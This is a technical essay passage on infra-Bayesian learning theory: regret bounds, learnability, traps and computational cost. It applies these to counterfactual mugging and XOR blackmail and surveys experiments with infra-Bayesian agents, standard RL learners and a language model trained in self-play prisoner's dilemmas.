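The change is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the mistake makes no difference and 1 if it produces entirely different histories. In the mugging, the chance of exposure is 0.5 and the distance is 1, so x can be as high as 0.5. A Nirvana reward of twice the ordinary maximum would be enough for any payoffs measured from zero, though a smaller one is enough for the mugging's actual payoffs. Under the second transparent rule, the chance of exposure is 0, so no positive x works.

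Kosoy mentions two variants built to remove this last obstacle. One, noisy infra-Bayesianism, introduces small errors. The other uses infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number, so a possibility with an infinitesimal probability can still count in the agent's calculation. *Belief functions and decision theory* describes related translations of pseudocausal and acausal hypotheses into causal and "surcausal" ones.

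Kosoy concedes that both variants might be contrived. In the variant with noise, an agent could assume a 1% error rate even if Omega never errs, and it would still learn to take only B. But it would need a reason to choose that rate. If the rate is too low, the noise won't make much difference unless the horizon is very long, while too high a rate may cause the agent to misjudge other problems.

Infra-Bayesian physicalism also has a weaker fairness condition, and it seems less contrived because Kosoy developed it for other reasons. But its learning theory is much less complete. Her sketch defines learning for a physicalist agent and requires the agent's regret to vanish as it gets more computing time, but she hasn't shown that any algorithm meets this requirement.

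## What has been proved about convergence?

An infra-Bayesian agent that already has the right hypothesis pays Omega and refuses the blackmailer. Gelb's optimality theorem doesn't show whether an agent that starts with many hypotheses, most of them wrong, comes to act on the right one. Such an agent must find a good policy without losing too much along the way.

### Infra-regret and learnability

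A hypothesis in this theory assigns to each policy a set of probability distributions over everything that might happen. Let W(π, H) be the highest expected loss of policy π under hypothesis H, with losses between 0 and 1 and later rounds discounted by γ. Gelb defines the infra-regret of π under H as

Reg(π, H) = W(π, H) − min W(π′, H),

where the minimum runs over all policies π′. Infra-regret is the gap between what the policy guarantees and the best guarantee possible under the hypothesis. (Gelb also uses the term for the average of this gap over a prior.)

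A class of hypotheses is learnable if there is a policy for each γ such that, for every hypothesis in the class, the infra-regret tends to zero as γ approaches 1. The policy may depend on γ but not on which hypothesis is true. The agent must therefore learn within a fraction of its horizon that shrinks towards zero.

Gelb also proves that an agent with a suitable prior finds such a policy by itself. If a countable class is learnable and the agent gives every hypothesis in it a positive weight, then the policy with the lowest weighted average of worst-case losses learns the class. The proof compares this policy with one that is known to learn the class. The known policy's weighted average regret tends to zero because finitely many hypotheses carry almost all the weight, and the agent's average can't be higher. A hypothesis with weight w contributes w times its regret to the average, so the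 agent's regret under that hypothesis is at most the average divided by w, which also tends to zero.

If the true environment satisfies a hypothesis, the environment's probabilities lie in the hypothesis's set for every policy, so the agent's real expected loss can't exceed the worst case over that set. An agent that learns the class therefore eventually earns, on average, at least what any true hypothesis in the class guarantees. Several hypotheses can be true at once, since each may describe a different part of the world, and the agent's average earnings must then eventually be at least the best of their guarantees.

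### What the guarantee implies for the two problems

For the mugging, the class must contain a hypothesis that connects the prize to the agent's policy, such as Gelb's supra-POMDP. This hypothesis guarantees $4,950 a round. An agent that would pay in a share p of all rounds averages 4,950p dollars against the real Omega. If its regret is at most $49.50 a round, it must therefore be willing to pay in at least 99% of rounds, and as its regret vanishes this share approaches 100%. (With discounting, earlier rounds count for more in the share.)

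In XOR blackmail, an agent that would pay in a share q of rounds loses an average of 100,000 + 900q dollars a round to an action predictor. The right hypothesis guarantees an average loss of no more than $100,000, so the agent's regret is 900q dollars a round. To bring q below 1%, the agent needs a regret below $9 a round, which is tiny compared with a possible loss of $1,000,000.

The simpler termite-rate model is also enough for the blackmail, since it gives the same guarantee.

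*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* claims that an agent with the right supra-POMDP among its hypotheses must converge to refusing the blackmail if it is to have low regret. For the mugging, the essay says only that paying is optimal, although the same reasoning applies. In both cases, one still has to show that low regret is achievable, which depends on the other hypotheses in the class.

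### Learning by refuting promises

An agent can learn by acting on the most attractive promise among its hypotheses until experience refutes it. The following example is an illustration and not an algorithm from the literature. Suppose that an agent in the mugging has three hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Best policy | Promised average per round |
|---|---|---|
| Heads always brings the prize | Refuse | $5,000 |
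| Heads brings the prize if the agent would pay on tails | Pay | $4,950 |
| Heads never brings the prize | Refuse | $0 |

The agent starts by refusing, because under the first hypothesis it would save its $100 and still collect on heads. When the coin first lands heads, after two rounds on average, the agent receives nothing and drops that hypothesis. It then pays on every tails and receives $10,000 on every heads, as the second hypothesis predicted, so it never tries the third. Learning costs it $9,900 on average.

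The Bayesian learner described earlier could refuse forever because it gave too little weight to the idea that paying brings prizes. The agent in this example ignores such weights, so an untested promise of $4,950 is enough to make it pay for a while.

In XOR blackmail, the agent would likewise test and soon drop the rival model in which paying prevents all the damage, while the termite-rate model's predicted payoff would hold up. As before, rival models that predict only slightly higher payoffs would take far longer to refute.

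Kosoy describes a natural learner for this theory that works similarly. Every so often, it picks a hypothesis that is plausible given its observations and follows the best policy for that hypothesis.

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) analyses a learner of this kind. In a robust bandit problem, each option has a credal set of possible outcome distributions. The learner chooses an option, and an adversary then picks a distribution from that option's set. Regret measures how far the learner's rewards fall short of the best worst-case average that someone who knew the sets could guarantee.

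A simple version of their learner works in blocks of n rounds:

1. It keeps an estimate of the average outcomes that the adversary can produce. The estimate starts small, so the worst cases look better than they are.
2. It picks the option with the best worst case under this estimate and repeats it for the whole block. If the estimate allows no outcome at all for some option, it tries that option first.
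3. It averages the block's outcomes. If the average lies outside the estimate, it enlarges the estimate to include it, which lowers the promises of the affected options.

Kosoy and Pathak show that the number of enlargements grows only with the logarithm of n. In all other blocks, the learner gets roughly what it expected, apart from random noise of about 1/√n. With n near T^(2/3), the regret after T rounds grows roughly as T^(2/3), and a refined version reduces this to √T. The learner may never discover everything the adversary could do, but outcomes that the adversary never produces can't hurt it.

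Appel and Kosoy use a prediction market instead. Each hypothesis has a bettor, and a bettor whose hypothesis is true profits whenever the market's predictions are far from it. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays constant. No bettor can profit forever, so the predictions must come to agree with every true hypothesis.

The market's prediction can agree with a true hypothesis and still be too high. Suppose an option's reward is at least 0.7 under the hypothesis, its real reward is 0.8, and the market predicts 0.9. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor that profits when predicted rewards exceed real ones. A second algorithm uses the market's predictions to choose among the options, weighing the reward it might give up against what it would learn.

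### Which hypotheses the theorems cover

The easiest class to learn consists of hypotheses in which each option has its own credal set and nothing carries over between rounds. The researcher David Matolcsi gives a short proof that this class can be learned. The agent chooses the option with the lowest average loss so far, but keeps trying the others, less and less often. Whatever the adversary does, the average loss of the best option can't stay above its guaranteed level. Any other option that the agent keeps choosing must have a lower average loss, or the agent would switch. Matolcsi also reports a theorem by Kosoy for hypotheses with finitely many hidden states, which requires that the agent can always reach any state from any other, whatever the adversary does.

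These results show that regret per round vanishes, but not how fast. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) proves a rate for hypotheses that impose linear constraints on the outcomes. In one of its examples, a city sets its traffic lights each day. The average number of leisure trips is constant, but the split between beach and cinema changes unpredictably. The algorithm's regret relative to the best setting for the worst possible split grows roughly as √T, where T is the number of rounds. When the best option is clearly better than the rest, regret can grow as slowly as log T.

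Appel and Kosoy give a general test for whether an algorithm can achieve a rate of this kind and improve the bound for linear constraints. They also study robust Markov decision processes, in which the agent sees the state at every step and the adversary chooses the next state's distribution from a credal set.

| Hypotheses | What the theorem says | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A credal set for each option | Learnable | Matolcsi |
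| Finitely many hidden states, each reachable from every other | Learnable | Kosoy, as Matolcsi reports |
| Linear constraints on outcomes | Regret of about √T | Kosoy; Appel and Kosoy |
| Episodes with visible states | Regret of about √T | Appel and Kosoy |
| Linear constraints, with options and outcomes forming balls | Regret of about √T in polynomial time | Kosoy and Pathak |

None of these theorems directly covers the supra-POMDPs for the mugging and the blackmail. They all use credal sets, whose distributions add up to 1, but in these supra-POMDPs a wrong prediction makes probability disappear. One could use a Nirvana state instead, but the agent could never leave it, so the theorem about hidden states wouldn't apply. The theorem about episodes doesn't apply either, because the agent can't see the predictor's forecast, which is part of the state. *Crisp supra decision processes* likewise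 gives regret bounds only for episodes in which the agent sees the state.

The termite-rate model keeps all its probability, but it also fails the condition on hidden states. The agent has no sure way to reach a state in which it holds a letter, because the adversary might never send one.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* implements infra-Bayesian planning for finite problems, but this doesn't prove the missing bound.

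### Choosing a whole policy each round

Appel and Kosoy allow a single decision to be a policy for an entire episode. If each round is an episode, the mugging and the blackmail each have just two options, "pay if asked" and "refuse if asked". The theorem about credal sets for separate options then applies to both problems. The older theory of ordinary bandits also applies, because the predictor's response gives each option a fixed distribution of rewards.

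Kosoy's thesis quotes a standard bound for ordinary bandits. For two options with rewards between −1 and 1, total regret after T rounds is at most 32 ln T / g + 6, where g is the difference between the options' average rewards. Rescaled to dollars, the bound limits regret in the mugging to about $2.30 a round over a million rounds. In the blackmail, it takes about 190 million rounds for the bound to fall below $900 a round, the cost of always paying.

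These theorems assume the agent chooses its answer before the coin lands or the letter arrives, as in the earlier proposal for one-round commitments, so they don't show that an agent that reconsiders after tails will learn to pay. The predictor must also know which option the agent has chosen. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm picks options at random, so a policy predictor would not respond to each option as the hypothesis describes.

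For very small hypothesis classes, one can check learnability directly. The following argument isn't a published result. Suppose an agent in the mugging has only two hypotheses, Gelb's supra-POMDP and one in which heads never brings a prize. The agent pays until the coin first lands heads, then pays forever if it gets the prize and refuses forever if it doesn't.

If heads never brings a prize, this policy costs an average of $100 in total, because the coin lands tails once on average before the first heads. If the supra-POMDP is true and Omega predicts correctly, the agent always pays and has no regret.

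The supra-POMDP also allows wrong predictions, which might mislead a learner. Suppose Omega wrongly predicts refusal in the first round. If the coin lands heads, the agent gets no prize, switches to refusing, and earns $0 a round from then on. If it lands tails, the agent contradicts the prediction, and the lost probability counts as $10,000 in every round. The average is $5,000 a round, slightly more than the $4,950 from correct predictions, so the wrong prediction is no worse for the agent than a correct one. The same comparison holds at every later round before the first heads. Learning costs the agent at most $100 in total, however long it plays, so the class is learnable.

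Wrong predictions don't help the adversary in the blackmail either. Each one removes at least a tenth of the probability, which is worth about $10,000 a round to the agent, while an agent misled into paying loses only $900 more a round. But a realistic learner would have far more than two hypotheses, and the theorems above don't establish which larger classes of supra-POMDPs are learnable.

### Traps and the choice of prior

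A class is unlearnable if it contains traps, meaning actions with permanent consequences that the agent can't foresee. Matolcsi's example has two hypotheses. Under one, a certain first move leads to the best outcome forever and the other move leads to the worst. Under the second hypothesis, the outcomes are swapped, so no policy has low regret under both.

The mugging contains no trap, since each round starts afresh, but the agent's hypothesis class might contain one. Suppose the class includes the hypothesis that paying on the first tails secures every later prize and refusing forfeits them all, as well as the opposite hypothesis. The class is then unlearnable, even if it also includes the truth about Omega, and the agent loses its guarantee. Matolcsi says that neither classical nor infra-Bayesian learning theory has a good account of what an agent should do about traps.

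If the class is learnable, any prior that gives every hypothesis some weight is sufficient for convergence as γ approaches 1. For a given γ, the weights can matter a lot. If the termite-rate model has a weight of one in a thousand, always paying the blackmailer adds only $0.90 a round to the agent's average regret. The agent may accept that loss to do slightly better under other hypotheses. The limit theorem doesn't determine what the agent will do at γ = 0.99.

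Readers of Gelb's introduction asked why the agent should average over hypotheses but assume the worst within each one. Kosoy replied that both measures are standard in learning theory and that her papers prove bounds for each hypothesis separately, without a prior. One reader also asked how an agent that can't assign probabilities to the details of the world could assign them to hypotheses. Kosoy suggested starting with a prior that favours simple but complete descriptions of the world, most of them too complex to compute with. The agent could then replace each description with a manageable partial hypothesis that includes it.

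### Are the guarantees too weak?

Matolcsi concluded that the general guarantees for infra-Bayesian learners are "pretty weak", though better than those of classical learning theory. A regret bound limits only the agent's total loss. If the environment allows more reward than any of the agent's true hypotheses guarantees, the agent can forgo the difference and still satisfy the bound.

He imagines an agent that has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand. One day the rain stops and the agent finds a coin in its pocket. None of its hypotheses explains this much good luck, so its guarantee no longer rules out touching the stove.

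In a more exact example, the agent loses 10 whenever it observes a 1 and nothing when it observes a 0. Playing action Y loses it 1 more than playing action X and has no other effect. The agent plays Y as long as the observations alternate perfectly between 0 and 1, and switches to X for good after the first deviation. If its hypotheses only give credal sets for each action, this policy has low regret under all of them, because an adversary that can keep the observations alternating could instead show a 1 nearly every time. The agent would then lose about 10 a round, compared with an average of 6 when the observations alternate and it plays Y. Yet in a world where the observations happen to alternate, the agent plays Y forever.

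A richer class with simple memory would include the alternating pattern, so a low-regret agent couldn't make this particular mistake. Matolcsi then considers a pattern with a 1 at every square-free position, meaning every number not divisible by a square such as 4 or 9. No hypothesis with finitely many states describes this pattern completely, but an incomplete model can specify that every fourth and every ninth observation is 0 and leave the rest open. Against an adversary that showed a 1 wherever this model allows, the agent would lose only about 0.59 a round more than it does under the square-free pattern. It would lose 1 if it were tricked into playing Y. Any policy that could be tricked this way would therefore have high regret, so low regret guarantees that a learner avoids the mistake, a guarantee classical learners lack.

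Choosing the best policy for a prior doesn't remove the problem if the prior is strange enough. In another of Matolcsi's examples, the observations spell out a Morse code message promising a long run of good observations if the agent plays Y until round 1,000. The good observations never come, and a new message promises them if the agent plays Y until round 10,000. A classical agent whose prior gives weight to such messages being true can keep falling for them for about 18% of its effective horizon. Matolcsi thinks an infra-Bayesian agent with a similar prior could be deceived in the same way.

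One proposed remedy is to add hypotheses that the agent loses at most c on average from everything apart from the stove. Matolcsi doubts that this works, because each hypothesis has to specify the period over which the average is taken. With any fixed period, the hypothesis would eventually fail in a world with ever longer runs of good and bad luck. If the period grew with the agent's horizon, the agent would lose too much by testing some hypotheses. His example is a stove that burns the agent for half its life and then turns things to gold.

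The objection also applies to XOR blackmail. Suppose the agent's best true hypothesis says termites strike at most 10% of houses, which guarantees a loss of no more than $100,000 a round. If the real rate is 9.9%, an agent that pays every letter loses 0.099 × 1,000,000 + 0.901 × 1,000 = $99,901 a round, so it meets the guarantee without ever learning to refuse. Ruling this out requires a hypothesis with a more accurate termite rate. Counterfactual mugging allows fewer bad choices, since an unexplained windfall of $50 a round would let the agent refuse Omega in only about 1% of rounds.

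Kosoy agreed that a regret bound doesn't rule out touching the stove, but argued that a natural algorithm would touch it only if some plausible hypothesis made that worthwhile. She also looked for a stricter standard than low regret that would exclude such behaviour, and found it hard to state. In her example, the agent loses 1 after observation q and nothing after observation p, and it loses 0.1 more by taking action b than action a. If the agent knows nothing about the observations, always choosing a is optimal. Choosing b after every p is also optimal if γ is high enough, because in the worst case p never comes. The second policy is better under some more specific hypotheses, since choosing b might make p more likely.

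She first proposed that the agent should converge to a policy that is best in a stronger sense under every true hypothesis. She withdrew the idea because two true hypotheses can have no best policy in common. She tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior may have to touch the stove occasionally, because it can never rule out that doing so has some benefit it hasn't yet discovered.

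This reply defends continued exploration but doesn't strengthen the guarantee. Matolcsi still considered the stove a problem, because his agent has already explored and been burned many times.

### The cost of computing

Even when a class is learnable, the agent may be unable to compute what to do. Matolcsi notes that finding the best policy for a prior is usually intractable, so an algorithm with low regret is a more realistic goal. Appel and Kosoy's algorithms achieve low regret but aren't efficient. For episodes with visible states, an earlier algorithm by Tian and colleagues is efficient, but its regret grows as T^(2/3). *Crisp supra decision processes* lists the existence of an efficient algorithm with √T regret as an open problem.

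Kosoy and Pathak answer this question for a narrower class, in which options and outcomes form balls in ordinary space, rewards are linear, and each hypothesis constrains the average outcome only through linear equations. Their algorithm has regret of about √T and runs in time polynomial in T and the size of the problem. They also show that several small generalisations are NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for any of them would also efficiently solve many problems that computer scientists believe are intractable.

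The definition of efficiency requires regret to grow no faster than T^c for some fixed c < 1, where T is the number of rounds. Without a required rate, any slow learner could count as efficient by postponing its long calculations until T was large enough to make the running time small relative to the number of rounds.

The repeated mugging fits the tractable case if the agent chooses a probability p of paying before each round, since its average reward, 4,950p, is linear in p. But a learner that knows it is choosing between two policies hardly needs such an algorithm. The amount of computation becomes a serious problem when the agent has a large class of hypotheses about many kinds of environment, and Omega's rule is just one of them.

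## What have experiments tested so far?

There appears to be no published test of an infra-Bayesian learner on counterfactual mugging or XOR blackmail. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues describe what they call the first working reinforcement learner based on infra-Bayesianism, published about six years after the theory was introduced. Their tests include Newcomb's problem but neither of these two. The closest evidence comes from ordinary learners in a game very similar to counterfactual mugging.

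### An infra-Bayesian agent in Newcomb's problem

The program stores the agent's beliefs as the corners of a set of a-measures. It has a finite list of policies, some of which choose actions at random. In each round, the agent calculates the worst-case value of every policy, picks the policy with the highest one and draws an action from it. It passes the policy and the action to the environment, then updates its beliefs on the result.

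Aryal and colleagues first checked the agent by giving it a single a-measure, so it had only one case to consider when looking for the worst. In four two-option bandit problems, its choices and regret exactly matched those of an ordinary Bayesian agent.

Their version of Newcomb's problem has small payoffs. Taking one box yields 10 or 0, and taking both yields 11 or 1. The predictor reads the probability p with which the agent takes one box. If its accuracy is α, it predicts one-boxing with probability (2α − 1)p + (1 − α). The agent's average reward is then

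10(1 − α) + 1 + (20α − 11)p.

One-boxing more often raises the agent's expected payoff when the predictor's accuracy is above 0.55 and lowers it when the accuracy is below 0.55. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent switched from two-boxing to one-boxing at an accuracy of 0.55 and earned the best possible average both above and below that threshold.

The test shows that the agent can choose well, but it doesn't show that the agent can learn, because its model contained the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start and didn't change with experience. The agent also didn't need the Nirvana trick, because its beliefs about the prediction depended directly on its policy. Any program that maximised the formula above would have made the same choices.

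Aryal and colleagues argue that their agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem for the correct reason, while an evidential decision theorist does so because it misunderstands what causes what. Both agents make the same choice there, but XOR blackmail could distinguish them, since only the evidential agent pays.

The agent also found the best policy in Death in Damascus, its asymmetric version and a coordination game. Some of these problems require random choices, which the value learners that Bell and colleagues studied had trouble with. But those learners had to discover the payoffs themselves.

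### Learning to avoid a trap

The agent does learn in another of the paper's tests, a two-armed bandit problem. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world, it has nothing else to learn. In a risky world, the arm with the 0.7 probability also has a small chance of causing a loss of 1,000.

Aryal and colleagues compared an infra-Bayesian agent with greedy Bayesian agents, which always chose the arm with the highest expected reward. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned ordinary probabilities to which arm was better but not to whether the world was risky, and it judged each arm by the worse of the two cases, risky or not.

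| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 0.650 | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.000 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 |

Thompson sampling hardly helped the Bayesian agent with the wrong prior, whose catastrophe rate was still 0.645.

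The regret figures fit a run of 100 rounds in which each pull of the trapped arm has a 1% chance of catastrophe. If so, each pull of the trapped arm adds 9.6 to regret on average, and the median infra-Bayesian run in the mostly risky setting included one such pull. In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4, so a regret of 39.6 means that the agent pulled the worse arm in 99 of the 100 rounds. It seems to have learned which arm gave higher rewards and then avoided that arm in case it was trapped.

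This is a fair illustration of the worst-case rule's benefits and drawbacks. It doesn't test the problem that motivated the theory, in which the agent's hypotheses don't include the truth. The badly calibrated Bayesian agent included the true world among its hypotheses but gave it too little weight. There is also no predictor that responds to the agent's policy. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their regret bounds are still linear, so the bounds don't guarantee convergence.

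### Seeing the coin before acting

The program handles only stateless problems, in which the agent faces the same choice every round and observes nothing beforehand. For a bandit, it records how often the agent has pulled each arm and how often that arm gave a reward. For Newcomb's problem, a policy is the probability of taking one box. The program cannot record that the coin in counterfactual mugging has landed tails in the current round, or represent a policy that depends on that result.

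Counterfactual mugging would fit this format if the agent chose between whole policies, as in the bandit version described earlier. But the agent would then choose before the coin toss, so the test would leave out the choice after tails, which the infra-Bayesian update is meant to handle. The program includes the update formula, but no published test has the agent observe anything between the prediction and its action.

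Theoretical models with the necessary states already exist. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, the series that contains Gelb's work on predictor problems, uses supra-POMDPs to describe both counterfactual mugging and XOR blackmail as repeated problems. Aryal and colleagues list multi-step decisions as a priority for future work, and they have begun some of that work.

### Ordinary learners and the tempting button

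Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, study environments that can simulate the agent and respond to what it would have done. One of their examples, Tempting Button, is nearly a repeated counterfactual mugging.

In each round, the agent sees a button with probability 0.25. If there is a button, the agent gains 1 for pushing it and loses 1 for not pushing it. If there is no button, the agent's action makes no difference. The environment instead simulates what the agent would have done if there were a button, and the agent loses 1 if it would have pushed it and gains 1 if it wouldn't have.

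Leaving the button alone corresponds to paying Omega, and a room without a button corresponds to heads. An agent that always pushes averages 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 per round, while one that never pushes averages +0.5. Yet whenever the agent sees a button, pushing it earns 2 more than leaving it and doesn't reduce later rewards.

The paper reports results for four standard learners over 100,000 steps, with five random seeds. Q-learning is the method described earlier, and DQN is a version that uses a neural network. A2C and PPO are policy-gradient learners, which adjust their policies directly. An agent that pushes with probability q averages 0.5 − q per round. The last column, which is not from the paper, uses this formula to calculate the average rate of pushing from each score.

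| Learner | Average reward per round | Implied rate of pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | −0.449 | 95% |
| DQN | −0.467 | 97% |
| A2C | −0.498 | almost 100% |
| PPO | −0.242 | 74% |

All four did worse than an agent that tossed a coin, which would average 0. PPO scored higher only because it pushed less often.

These results agree with the calculations for the mugging, where both value learners and policy-gradient learners learn to refuse. They also fit Bell and colleagues' theorem, since pushing is the only ratifiable choice when the button is present. The game's payoffs differ from Omega's, but that shouldn't matter to a learner that ignores the rewards its disposition brings in other rounds. The game has no counterpart to the blackmail, in which the agent's disposition also affects what it observes.

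Alexander and colleagues also propose a modification called the reality check. The modified agent checks whether it would have taken the actions recorded in its history. If not, it concludes that it is in a simulation and repeats one fixed action from then on. The modification significantly improved the performance of DQN and PPO in two environments that combined a pole-balancing task with rules about the agent's hypothetical behaviour.

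The check wouldn't help against Omega. To predict the agent, Omega keeps the agent's real history and changes only the latest observation from heads to tails. The agent really took the recorded actions, so the history passes the check and the agent still refuses to pay.

### Selection instead of learning

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) uses evolutionary simulations to compare agents that follow functional decision theory with agents that follow causal decision theory. The agents have fixed rules and don't learn, but selection changes how common each rule is in the population. They play the prisoner's dilemma, Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, and a beauty contest, in which players try to guess what others will guess.

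The transparent version of Newcomb's problem comes closest to the mugging, because the agent has to give up money after seeing something that seems to make doing so pointless. But unlike a value learner, selection acts on an agent's total payoff, including the payoff from situations in which the agent had no decision to make. In a population of payers and refusers that met Omega many times, the payers would average $4,950 more a round and would spread, even if no individual understood why. Success under selection is therefore better evidence that a policy pays well than that an agent could learn it from its own rewards.

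### A language model trained against its copies

In 2026, researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a language model from Moonshot AI, on 32 versions of a prisoner's dilemma played against a copy of itself. In the basic version, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1.

For each version, the model produced 16 answers at every training step. The researchers scored each answer by its average result against the others, and reinforced it according to how far its score was above or below the group's average. Ignoring the small effect of leaving an answer out of its own comparison, if a share p of the answers cooperate, cooperating scores 2p − 1 and defecting scores 2p. The group's average is p, which is highest when every answer cooperates. But a defector always scores 1 more than a cooperator in the same group, so training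 makes defection more common.

(In some versions, a lone defector got 10. The best shared policy would then be to cooperate about 56% of the time, but the training still favours defection.)

The policy-gradient learner in counterfactual mugging goes wrong in the same way. Its update compares actions while holding the policy fixed, and leaves out the gain from being an agent that is more likely to cooperate.

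The researchers also tested whether this training changed the model's opinions. In a test with 1,000 samples, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory correct after 70 training steps as it was before. On 130 benchmark questions about decision theory, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with evidential decision theory to agreeing only with causal decision theory, and two moved the other way.

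Before training, when Kimi didn't favour causal decision theory, it mostly preferred functional decision theory or something close to it. A shift from functional to causal reasoning would change its choice in counterfactual mugging but not in XOR blackmail. This prediction is based on Kimi's stated opinions, and the reported results don't include its behaviour in either problem. Kimi also read the rules in its prompt and already knew the philosophical debate, whereas the learners considered here must discover the rules from their rewards. The researchers expect the pressure towards causal reasoning to be weaker in more general training.

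### The missing experiment

A direct test could build on the environments designed by Alexander and colleagues, which create an untrained copy of the agent and give it the same training as the original. Omega would predict the agent's answer on tails by showing tails to the copy and recording what it did. Rewinding the real agent wouldn't work as well, because the agent would remember the first attempt.

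Omega is an action predictor if the copy and the original use the same random numbers, and a policy predictor if it reads only the copy's probabilities and samples its own prediction from them. If the agent commits to a policy for a block of rounds, the copy must share that commitment.

The learners should start with no information about the rules, the payoffs or the predictor's accuracy. They should include a value learner, a Bayesian learner with a list of POMDPs as its hypotheses, a learner that compares policies over blocks, and an infra-Bayesian learner. The infra-Bayesian learner's list would include the correct supra-POMDP and false hypotheses, such as that heads always brings the prize or that paying prevents termites.

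A fifth agent would have the same hypotheses as the infra-Bayesian learner, including the Nirvana reward, but would update by ordinary conditioning. Any difference between these two agents would come from the infra-Bayesian update alone.

The theory discussed so far leads to these predictions:

| Learner | Mugging | Blackmail, action predictor | Blackmail, policy predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value learner | Refuses | Pays | Refuses if it settles, but may cycle and mostly pay |
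| Bayesian learner with POMDPs | Depends on its prior | Depends on its prior | Depends on its prior |
| Block learner | Pays | Refuses | Refuses |
| Infra-Bayesian learner | Pays | Refuses | Refuses |
| The same, with ordinary conditioning | Refuses | Pays | Pays |

The last two rows assume that the learner uses deterministic policies and has learned to act on the correct hypothesis. No convergence theorem yet covers a learner with a large class of such hypotheses, so the fourth row's prediction about what the learner chooses also relies on a conjecture about what it learns.

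The main measure should be the agent's disposition, meaning what it would do on tails or on receiving a letter. The experimenter can test this after every round by asking a copy of the agent, even if neither event occurred. Calculating expected regret from the agent's probability of paying removes the noise from coin tosses and termite infestations. The experimenter should also record the whole run, because a learner that cycles between paying and refusing could seem to have settled on one if only the final rounds were examined.

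The noise remains a problem for the learner itself. Raising the blackmailer's demand to $100,000 would raise the average cost of being a payer from $900 to $90,000 a round, which would shorten the block learner's test from nearly 900,000 rounds of each policy to about 80. The demand would still be far less than the $1,000,000 termite damage, so a value learner facing an action predictor should still learn to pay.

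Testing convergence would require repeating each run with γ closer and closer to 1 and checking whether the infra-Bayesian learner's regret per round falls towards zero. Low regret at γ = 0.99 alone could depend on the weights in the learner's prior.

Another variation would let the learner remember being simulated. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) includes games in which an agent can't tell a simulation from reality, and a simulator deploys the agent only if it behaved as intended in every test. In counterfactual mugging, Omega could simulate tails whenever the coin lands heads, and the learner could remember both the simulation and the prize that follows. Half of its experiences of tails would then be simulations, in which paying brings $10,000, and half would be real, in which paying costs $100. Paying would bring an average of $4,950, so even a value learner should learn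 to pay.

The same change wouldn't stop a value learner from learning to pay the blackmailer. Suppose the blackmailer simulates a letter in every round, and the learner can't tell simulated letters from real ones. If it answers both kinds the same way and assigns the whole round's loss to each answer, its average loss per remembered letter is about $53,600 when it pays and $181,800 when it refuses.

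The experiment should also include the transparent version of Newcomb's problem in which Omega fills box B only if it predicts that the agent would take B alone on seeing it full. This is the only one of Gelb's examples that the infra-Bayesian method is expected to fail. Adding noise to Omega's rule should lead the agent to the better policy if its horizon is long enough.
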